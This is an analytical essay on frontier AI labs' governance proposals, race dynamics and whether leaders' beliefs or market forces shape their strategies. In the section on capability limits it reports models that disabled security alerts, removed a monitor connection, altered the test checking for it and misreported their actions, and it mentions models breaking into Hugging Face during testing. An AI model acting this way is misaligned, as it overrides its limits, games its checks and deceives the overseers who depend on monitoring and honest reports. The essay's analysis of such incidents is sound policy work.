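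Enforcement is the weakest step. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot stop a determined government. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country that expelled AI inspectors might need much less than four years to build a dangerous system, and model weights are far easier to copy and hide than uranium.

Merging the labs would end the race between them rather than regulate it, but companies with rival investors, customers and government contracts would have to give up their independence. Huxiu asks who would lead the merged organisation, since the struggle for power would continue inside it. CERN avoids much of this trouble because hardly anyone can sell its discoveries, whereas a frontier model is worth a great deal of money as soon as it works.

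Altman's label for the single-firm ending is a little unfair to Yudkowsky. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, as an example of how drastic an action might have to be to stop others from building dangerous AI, but he said he was not recommending it. Some OpenAI employees took the label as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its leading figures. Amodei rejects that view of his strategy, writing that the race to the top is about setting an example for other labs, not finishing a safe AI before they finish an unsafe one.

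Altman's refusal to slow down makes the outcome he dislikes, a single dominant firm, more likely. If every lab keeps racing until there is an agreement, and no agreement comes, one firm may end up dominant without anyone having chosen it. He could answer that a lab that falls behind loses its influence over the negotiations. Anthropic has always given much the same reason for building at the frontier.

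### The manifestos of July and August

Axios sees the public plans released over the summer as answers to one question, whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. Hassabis proposed a standards body on 14 July. On 24 July Huang argued that open models help defenders, and on 27 July Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests and tighter limits on China's access to chips. Zuckerberg replied the next day that everyone should have superintelligence. In August he extended this, arguing that many AI systems with different owners would keep one another in check.

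Also on 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to help create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to escape human control. Axios counted more than 1,200 signatures, and a later report gave 1,134. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* explains pacing as deliberately slowing AI progress to gain time for other precautions, such as better alignment or tighter security at biology laboratories.

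The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down but didn't ask them to do it now, which made the petition easy to support. Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it, and that governments, not companies, should hold the tools and decide when to use them. Building those tools still leaves the hardest decision for later, because someone has to recognise when it is time to use them. The lab with the best evidence that the time has come will usually be the one with the most to lose by stopping.

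### Hassabis's referee

Hassabis modelled his Frontier AI Standards Body on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under federal supervision. *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) reports that the industry would probably fund it, and that independent experts and representatives of the open-source community would take part. The body would design tests and work with national laboratories on those that concern national security. Labs would publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and strengthen their cybersecurity.

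At first, labs could volunteer a model for testing up to 30 days before its release. Passing the tests might later become a condition for selling it. Constantin (2026) adds in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could slow the whole industry if necessary. The proposal differs greatly from the "Demis plan" that Altman described, since the labs would stay separate and keep competing.

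Hassabis's plan works if a month of testing can reveal the important risks, and if the main danger begins when customers get the model. The second condition is doubtful, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests before release. A lab that used a powerful model only for its own research would also never have to submit it for testing. Hassabis could fix this by moving the tests earlier, but inspectors would then need access to a company's most valuable secrets.

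Critics worry more about who would run the body. 葉 cites an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who thinks companies have to put their shareholders first, so the industry cannot regulate itself. Another analyst thought other countries would distrust tests designed around American national security. A supporter pointed to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's reactors. It is a good precedent in one way, because an accident at one company would hurt all of them. But those companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they did not lose customers to a competitor that skipped an inspection.

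Hassabis's plan is the closest of these to being carried out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. They still disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave testing to outside evaluators.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei would rather rely on law. In November he outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. A draft that Anthropic gave to members of Congress in October would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also require labs to undergo two independent safety assessments a year.

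The speed limit, the most original part, would require a lab with a much stronger new model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait gives people time to study the new model while its influence on its successors is still small. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. Amodei combines the speed limit with export controls and talks with China because he thinks a slowdown among democracies is safe only while they stay ahead.

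The plan can succeed only if 60 to 90 days is long enough to find a serious flaw and China either joins in or stays at least that far behind. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the best public models, which leaves little room for error. But the gap to unreleased American models is larger, and a wait doesn't stop all progress, since staff can keep working with older models.

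It would be hard to say what counts as helping. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, almost every tool the researchers use has some AI in it. Inspectors would have to tell whether a new model had fixed a spreadsheet or improved a training method. A lab could also avoid the rule by releasing many small upgrades, none "much stronger" than the one before.

Congress would have to act quickly too. In June, Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello (Amodei). Democrats will control both houses from January. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the plan as a federal floor that states could build on. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) found that the plan had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Zuckerberg and Huang think such rules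 would burden newcomers and protect the leading companies.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's September essay for a different reason. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation, but he doubts that Amodei should write it, because Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. This is a good reason for legislators to write their own version, but it doesn't show that a mandatory wait is a bad idea.

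### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman published a different proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but only after showing they had enough safeguards for the next level. Amodei would control how fast AI advances, whereas Altman and Brockman would also temporarily cap how capable it may become.

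The plan depends on a measure of capability that labs cannot easily evade. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which its post calls the "closest approximation of model IQ", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity is another way to express the loss that scaling laws predict:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.67 gives a perplexity of about 14. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

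Perplexity is useful as a measure of raw learning from text because it is a single number that changes smoothly with scale. But labs now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The score also doesn't account for how many copies a lab runs or how long they think. A low perplexity on unseen text is hard to fake, but a lab can easily fake a high one by making the model predict badly during the test. Models passed people at predicting text years ago, so the score doesn't measure how far ahead of people they are at anything else.

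OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That limit may come soon. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to supervise it, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026). In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had weakened its monitoring while doing ordinary work. One, told not to send messages on the office chat service Slack, also turned off automatic security alerts. The other removed a connection to a monitor, altered the test that checked for it and then misreported what it had done. OpenAI had no satisfactory explanation, and did not conclude that the models were trying to escape supervision.

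Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They do say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically implies that Altman could do something about the pace himself. Landymore overlooks OpenAI's pause in September, which the company says hurt its competitive position. But that pause lasted only a few weeks, and Altman's October remarks suggest OpenAI would not stay below a limit while rivals passed it.

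### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads AI at Microsoft, set up a superintelligence team there in November 2025. He calls its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI built to "work for, in service of, people and humanity", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. His essay announcing the team described a more distinctive aim. He wanted systems that concentrate on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and have limited autonomy, rather than an all-purpose entity that keeps improving itself.

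AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can achieve a great deal. Suleyman's plan works if such systems can deliver most of what people want from superintelligence, so that nobody has much reason to build general ones. Recent progress makes this less likely. General language models have solved famous problems in mathematics, and the same models write software and sell well. Even if Microsoft kept its own systems narrow, Suleyman has no way to stop other companies from building general ones.

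### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Slower progress and better tests do not settle who will make decisions once AI makes them better than people do. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had silently accepted a future in which AI gradually takes over running companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball wants people to reject that consensus. OpenAI published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

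Others aimed the criticism more directly at Anthropic, though without naming it. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*). Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Mills collected statements by Amodei that vary widely. In February he told The New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, though society would need time to adapt. The same month, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to human scientists. In an essay that year, he described one possible economy in which AI distributes resources, perhaps according to principles derived from human values.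 He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well than AI would.

These statements don't show a wish to surrender humanity's future. Letting software drive a car or choose a drug dose delegates a limited decision, which people can take back if the results are bad. But people who depended on an economy run by AI might be unable to change it. Amodei offered such an economy only as a possibility, but it is the one his critics have most reason to worry about.

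The critics also cite an Anthropic slide, which came out in a lawsuit, that described the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". "Ruled" is a strange word to choose if the company wanted people to stay in control, but the slide is several years old and was about product vision, and the phrase may have been partly a joke. Mills also reports, from unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees think people should in many cases hand over authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

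Anthropic's critics also compete with it, and they have political reasons to sound reassuring. Mills writes that some AI leaders fear that talk of a handover is feeding a public backlash. The critics' products also encourage people to delegate. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI boasted that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, according to The AI Downside. Nobody can closely check three days of work in one day, so people may keep the formal right to decide while AI makes most of the choices in practice. Ball's worry that this will happen without anyone wanting it applies to OpenAI at least as much as to Anthropic.

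### One lab gets six months ahead

Suppose a lab's automated researchers produce a model that its rivals could not match for six months. The lab has not released it and wants to use it to build the next one. Some researchers doubt that such a thing is near. After Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained that big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train", as quoted by Scientific American. But the plans exist largely to deal with this case, and they lead to very different instructions:

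| Plan | The leading lab | Its rivals | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Opens the model and its training to inspectors | Accept the same inspections | Give the agency access and punish violations |
| Merger | Brings the model into a joint lab | Join and end separate frontier work | Approve the merger and share the models |
| Hassabis's standards body | Submits the model for tests before release | Do the same with their models | Supervise the body and help with security tests |
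| Amodei's legislation | Waits 60 to 90 days before using the model to build the next | Wait too when they reach that level | Enforce the wait, block unsafe training and restrict chip exports |
| OpenAI's limits | Stays below the limit until it proves its safeguards | May catch up to the same limit | Help to decide where the limit is |
| Suleyman's approach | Restricts the model to particular problems | Do the same voluntarily | No clear role |
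| Zuckerberg's balance of power | Gives many people access | Build enough computing power to keep up | Use the model early to protect critical systems |
| One dominant firm | Uses its lead to stop everyone else | Lose their computing power | Probably act too late |

A lab can follow some of these plans together by letting inspectors in, waiting 90 days and proving that its safeguards work before going further. But Hassabis's plan would require nothing of the lab until it wanted to release the model, and by then it might have built two more models.

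A lab can keep its lead if it waits to use a new model for research, but its lead shrinks if it stops improving its models. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and its new model doubles the speed of its research. If it uses the model at once, it makes six months of progress in the next three months while its rivals make three, so its lead grows to nine months. If it waits 90 days and works at its rivals' speed, its lead stays at six months. If it stops improving its models, its lead shrinks to three months in that time and is gone after six. The leader therefore gives up fairly little under Amodei's wait, which makes the wait easier to accept, but it doesn't reduce the leader's power over everyone else. OpenAI's limit could let rivals catch up if proving the safeguards took long enough.

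The plans conflict most directly over access. Amodei wants the lab to protect the model's weights from theft, especially by China, while Zuckerberg wants the lab to give many people access quickly. Selling access through a closed service might partly satisfy both. But if the model is good enough at AI research, every customer could use it to build a stronger model, and the 90-day wait would have to apply to all of them.

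An international agency would also conflict with Amodei's aim of keeping advanced chips away from Chinese labs. The agency would need those labs to admit inspectors, and Beijing might well refuse inspection by the countries restricting its access to chips. There is some precedent for doing both, since the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting technology exports to it. Washington and Beijing have also begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

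As of early December 2026, the mandatory waits, limits and inspections were all still proposals. If a lab got six months ahead now, its own leaders would probably make the first decision, and they might not tell their rivals or the government that they had a decision to make.

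## Beliefs or market forces: which explains the strategies better?

If a lab pulled far ahead tomorrow, a good deal would depend on whether its leaders act on what they say they believe. Their record so far fits three explanations:

- **Leaders' beliefs determine strategy.** Two leaders in the same business position would run their labs differently, and each would keep the same strategy when that position changed.
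- **Business position determines strategy, and beliefs justify it afterwards.** Labs in the same position would act alike whoever ran them, and leaders would find new principles soon after their position changed.
- **Beliefs fix the starting point, and markets then pull the labs together.** Labs would differ most when they were young, and become more alike as they needed more money and customers.

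These explanations are hard to separate because a founder's beliefs also help create the company's business position. In 2017 an OpenAI program beat a top player of the video game Dota 2, and the founders began to discuss how a nonprofit could pay for much more computing. O'Brien writes in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) that people still dispute how far profit motivated OpenAI's later restructuring, but that costs clearly limited its options. Those costs were high because the founders believed in scaling.

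### Studies of managers who change companies

Management researchers have argued for decades about how much leaders matter. *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) proposed that the backgrounds of top managers "partially" predict a company's strategy and performance. Newcastle University's *Upper Echelons Theory* explains that a market offers far more information than anyone can absorb, so managers' experience and values affect where they look, what they notice and how they interpret it. For example, Hassabis and Sutskever could both read Google's paper on the transformer, but only Sutskever bet his lab on language models.

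The theory applies only where managers have discretion. Researchers have found stronger effects in computer companies than in natural gas companies, and in the United States than in Japan. Managers under heavy pressure also seem to rely more on their own habits of mind, because they have no time for a full analysis. Both findings suggest that leaders should matter a lot at AI labs.

To test whether individual managers influence company decisions, Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 managers who had each worked for at least two of about 600 large American companies. After accounting for facts about each company and year, they found that knowing who the managers were explained, on average, over four percentage points more of the variation in decisions such as how much to borrow. For acquisitions, it explained about 11 points more. Managers also carried habits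 to their next job. If a manager's first company had borrowed 1% more than expected, the second borrowed about 0.5% more.

However, boards don't hire managers at random. A board that wants to buy other companies may look for a manager who has done so before, and the manager then gets the credit for the board's plan. Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured a causal effect. They found that policies changed only after the manager arrived, but a board with a plan might wait for the right person before carrying it out.

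Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied unplanned changes of chief executive, mostly caused by death or illness, in a sample of 8,615 companies. Their summary, posted by Small (2011) as *Managers Who Lack Style*, reports no significant unusual changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability afterwards. In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and mostly got weaker results. When they randomly assigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked, the managers seemed to matter about as much as before. This suggests that the original method finds "style" even where there can't be any.

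Alexandr Wang may not have caused Meta's shift toward closed models. Meta released its first one after he arrived, but Zuckerberg had warned soon after recruiting him that the company might publish less. Zuckerberg may have hired Wang because he wanted someone who would build a product to sell.

### How much of the "CEO effect" is luck

Other researchers study profits instead of decisions. They account for differences in profitability due to the year, the industry and the company, then measure how much of the total variation is associated with the CEO. Most estimates of this "CEO effect" are near 15%.

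Markus Fitza suspected that much of the apparent effect of chief executives on profits was luck. A chief executive serves for only a few years, so even if profits were random, some would have better averages than others. In 2014 he estimated that chief executives accounted for 17.7% of the variation in profits. When he replaced the real profits with random numbers, he still got 13.3%, which left only about four percentage points for actual leadership.

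*Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) argued that Fitza had used the wrong statistics. It found a CEO effect of 13.0% in the real data and none in the random data after a standard correction for the number of variables. A method designed for data on people within companies within industries gave 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data. *How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2017) replied that under more realistic assumptions about luck, the effect is almost indistinguishable from chance whatever the method. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) also found a large effect with a newer technique, but it shrank markedly when they corrected for the number of variables.

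Researchers have not settled this dispute, and it bears on strategy only indirectly. A CEO effect of 20% means that a fifth of the variation in profitability is associated with who is in charge, not that the leader makes a fifth of the decisions. If two leaders followed opposite strategies and earned the same profits, the CEO effect would be zero.

### Founders are a special case

Founders run most AI labs, and founders seem to matter more than hired managers. Becker and Hvide's *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* examines how start-ups fared after nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs died. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the study used Norwegian tax records covering 73,000 firms and counted as an entrepreneur anyone who had owned at least 10% at the start. Among larger start-ups, a death reduced sales by about 60% on average.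 Becker and Hvide attribute the damage mainly to losing that particular person, not to the disruption of changing leaders. But an entrepreneur may be hard to replace because of skills or contacts, so the result doesn't show that beliefs matter.

Research on imprinting bears more directly on beliefs. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations keep features from the time of their founding long after conditions change. James Baron, Michael Hannan and colleagues later followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They found that founders' early ideas about how to manage people had lasting effects, and that more staff left when a company changed its approach. Anthropic is a plausible example of imprinting, because its founders hired people who shared their fears and gave the company a legal form that reflected them.

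Private ownership may also increase a leader's influence. *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?* (Quigley, Chirico and Baù, 2021) estimated the CEO effect at 23.8% in large private Swedish companies and 16.6% in large public ones. The gap was larger among companies of similar size, industry and profitability. If this applies to AI, Amodei may have less freedom now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly.

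AI labs operate in a complex environment, and Dessein and Santos argue from a theoretical model in *Managerial Style and Attention* that such environments magnify small differences between managers. Managers have limited attention and devote it to what they already understand best, so two people with slightly different expertise can end up running very different companies.

Leaders therefore probably matter more at AI labs than at ordinary companies, but nobody can measure how much more. This comparison covers only eight labs, and they have rarely changed leaders. The studies also measure debt, acquisitions and profits, not whether a company publishes its weights or delays a dangerous model. The best natural test so far, Google DeepMind's change of leader in August 2026, is a poor one because Hassabis had already been handing over Gemini for about a year.

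### Why organisations grow alike

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, ask why organisations in the same field become so similar even as their leaders try to change them. They name three pressures, and each exists in AI:

- **Coercive pressure** comes from governments and others with power over an organisation. California's SB 53 now requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, whatever its leader thinks of the risks.
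- **Mimetic pressure** leads organisations to copy others when they don't know what will work. Google rushed out a chatbot after ChatGPT, and several labs followed Anthropic into coding agents.
- **Normative pressure** comes from a shared profession. Researchers read the same papers and move between labs, taking methods and standards with them.

None of these pressures requires leaders to be insincere, or even to change their minds. Some can also make a lab more careful, as when OpenAI imitated Anthropic by accepting embedded evaluators.

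### How teams that fear disaster can still cause one

Imitation doesn't explain why leaders who fear a catastrophe would take more risk of causing one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied this with a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
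3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals, ranging from 0, when it doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

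Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all of them have chosen the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to the team, so it expects to gain *ε × s × e/μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε/n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

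s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster, 1 − *s*, is:

| Number of teams | Moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5) | Maximum enmity (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 75% | 87.5% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not forecasts. More teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. More enmity makes winning more valuable. Yet every team would do better if all chose complete safety, since each would have the same chance of winning and there would be no disaster. No team can get that result alone, because a team that becomes more careful by itself mainly makes itself more likely to lose the race.

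Labs can become alike this way without anyone lying. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, points out that the limits Amodei proposed in September depend on the whole industry coordinating, not on Anthropic acting alone. In the model, someone who sincerely fears disaster would say this, but so would someone who wanted credit for caution without making any sacrifice.

Beliefs still matter in the model because they affect enmity, which measures how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a disaster. Leaders will take more care if they become more afraid of disaster, and less if they become more suspicious of rivals. Musk feared that Hassabis would become a dictator, and Amodei did not trust Altman. Those beliefs led to new labs, which increased the number of teams and the enmity between them.

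Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging teams. OpenAI's charter had a clause for this purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute. In it, OpenAI promised that if the race reached its late stages, it would stop competing with a careful project that shared its values and help that project instead. By October 2026, Altman was telling staff that OpenAI could not let competitors gain on it while it waited for an agreement.

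Knowing more about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and is the same 67% if all capabilities are known to both teams. Public benchmarks give labs a good deal of this information. Extra teams reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skipping precautions. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

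In practice, safety has commercial benefits as well as drawbacks. Businesses want reliable models, and OpenAI would have risked its reputation by releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The race also does not explain some carelessness, such as xAI's delay in publishing its safety tests. The race model assumes a single winner, but several labs have been near the frontier for years. It is most useful for the scenario leaders say they fear, in which the first lab to automate its research leaves the others behind.

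### Comparing the labs

The table sets each leader's stated belief beside what someone who knew only the lab's business position might have expected.

| Lab | Stated belief | What position alone predicts | What the lab did | Costly choice that fits the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Society adapts best to gradual releases | Release often to win users and investors | Released often and kept its best models closed | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though releasing it was risky too |
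| Anthropic | A careful lab at the frontier makes AI safer | Sell reliable closed models to businesses | Did so, and dropped its pledge to stop training | Refused the Pentagon's terms |
| Google DeepMind | AI should serve science first | Protect search and sell cloud services | Gave away AlphaFold, then concentrated on Gemini | Years of unprofitable research, which Google paid for |
| Meta | Nobody should control AI alone | Give models away until customers will pay for them | Gave away Llama, then sold its best models | None that is clear |
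| Mistral | Europe and its companies need AI they control | Sell independence to European customers | Did so, and opened its flagship | Opened Large 4, at a small cost |
| xAI | AI is coming anyway, and should seek truth | Spend heavily to catch up | Built quickly, then rented capacity to rivals | Musk backed SB 1047, which failed |
| DeepSeek | Openness is part of a research culture | Open weights while chips are short, and higher prices when demand grows | Opened its best models and cut prices | Gave up revenue and, until 2026, outside investment |
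| Moonshot | In 2024, that closed models would win | Open weights once a rival gives away a strong model | Opened its best models | None, since openness contradicted the belief |

Business position predicts most of these strategies fairly well. It does best with Moonshot, whose founder changed his mind after DeepSeek's success, and with Meta, which became less open once it had something to sell. But such predictions are easy to make after the event, and they explain little if business position could also account for the opposite decision. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, for example, one could have said that a company planning to sell shares needed the revenue and could not risk a fight with the government.

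Companies that had plenty of money but different convictions offer a useful comparison. Stratechery's *Tech Philosophy and AI Opportunity* attributes technology companies' AI strategies to both their business opportunities and their philosophies. Apple generated $118 billion in free cash flow in its 2024 financial year, yet it bought AI chips slowly. AI posed little immediate threat to its device sales, and Apple has always seen computers as tools that help people do their own work.

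Google invested early and heavily in AI, even though an assistant that gives one right answer leaves little room for advertisements. Stratechery attributes this to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had always wanted a computer that gave people the answer. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is better evidence of conviction than its spending since 2022, when ChatGPT threatened search and made the business case for investing obvious.

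The table also supports the idea that market forces make labs more alike. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns, Google turned DeepMind towards products and DeepSeek accepted outside money. Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026) says that, without regulation, competition may continue to narrow the differences between Anthropic and its rivals.

The narrowing has been uneven, though. In the same weeks of early 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training and refused the Pentagon. Keeping the pledge could have made Anthropic fall behind the frontier, while refusing the Pentagon lost it customers and led to a legal fight. If its leaders believe they do good mainly by being at the frontier, they would give up revenue more readily than their position. The pattern does not hold for Google, which gave up its ban on AI for weapons even though it could have kept the ban without falling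 behind in research.

Most of the costly choices also needed a funder who could afford them. High-Flyer's profits allowed Liang to refuse investors, and Google's advertising revenue paid for AlphaFold. Leaders' beliefs may therefore influence strategy most when the lab has money that doesn't depend on its models.

### Who can overrule the leader

A leader who wants to follow a costly belief also needs the power to do it:

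| Lab | Who can overrule the leader | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nobody in practice, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes | Outside shareholders have repeatedly failed to end this arrangement |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Nobody in practice, because Musk has voting control | xAI dropped its legal duty to consider the public good |
| OpenAI | The board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints | An earlier board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days |
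| Anthropic | The board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects | The Trust did not prevent the change to the safety pledge |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Google refused the lab's plans for independence |

If beliefs were the main influence on strategy, the leaders with the most control should have been the most consistent. Zuckerberg has as much control as anyone, yet Meta has changed its policy on open weights more than any other lab here. A leader with that much control can act on a conviction or drop it without asking anyone. Hassabis, by contrast, seems to have held much the same beliefs since 2010, but Google decided which of them DeepMind could act on.

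Governments can sometimes hold a company to a founding promise it no longer wants to keep. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its commercial arm. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 the nonprofit said it would keep control. The Future of Life Institute notes that Nevada, where Musk registered xAI, lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that strays from its mission. xAI no longer faces that risk because it gave up its benefit corporation status.

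Employees are an informal check. Umoh borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving an institution that seems to be going wrong ("exit") and trying to change it from inside ("voice"). At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated the board by threatening a mass exit. Google employees objected to the Pentagon deal from inside the company, with no visible effect. Exit is more powerful because rivals compete for the same few researchers, but it works only if enough people agree, and OpenAI's employees used the threat of it to protect the leader from the directors.

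### Whether talk of danger is marketing

Many critics suspect that AI leaders talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. Vox describes a related accusation from accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible with little regulation. They say Anthropic calls for safety rules because start-ups could not afford the tests and compliance staff the rules would require. They also say that talk of danger gives large labs an excuse to keep their models closed.

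Several leaders expressed the fear before they had anything to sell, which counts against the simplest version of this charge. Legg named AI as his greatest worry in 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and had no product. Musk was warning about AI in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei co-wrote a paper on preventing AI accidents in 2016, while he worked at Google. Vox reports that in the mid-2010s he and his sister shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good and came to see AI as a major threat.

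The heads of the companies that sold the most technology played down the danger of AI, which suggests that talk of extinction wasn't good for business. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Altman sounded more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and in late 2023 he said that he didn't think everyone would go extinct.

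But even a sincere warning about AI can help a lab attract researchers and investors. In June 2015 Altman predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" first. He was probably half joking, but the remark shows that he saw the danger and the business opportunity together from the start. Although early statements show where the fear came from, they don't explain why a company repeats it ten years later.

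Political spending is a better guide to what companies want now, and it differs between the labs. By March 2026, according to Vox, Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. A rival group, which backs candidates who want federal law to override state AI rules, had received $100 million from accelerationists, including leading investors in OpenAI. The accusation that labs warn of danger to get regulation that protects them therefore fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, which opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 despite Altman's earlier warnings.

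Even in Anthropic's case, self-interest does not fully explain the support for regulation. Vox notes that the company helped write the safety laws in New York and California, which also apply to Anthropic, and its support for regulation has made it enemies in Washington. Vox also points out that accelerationists have an interest in the outcome, because investors in AI companies gain from weaker rules. Amodei can want regulation because he fears AI and still benefit if the rules burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic.
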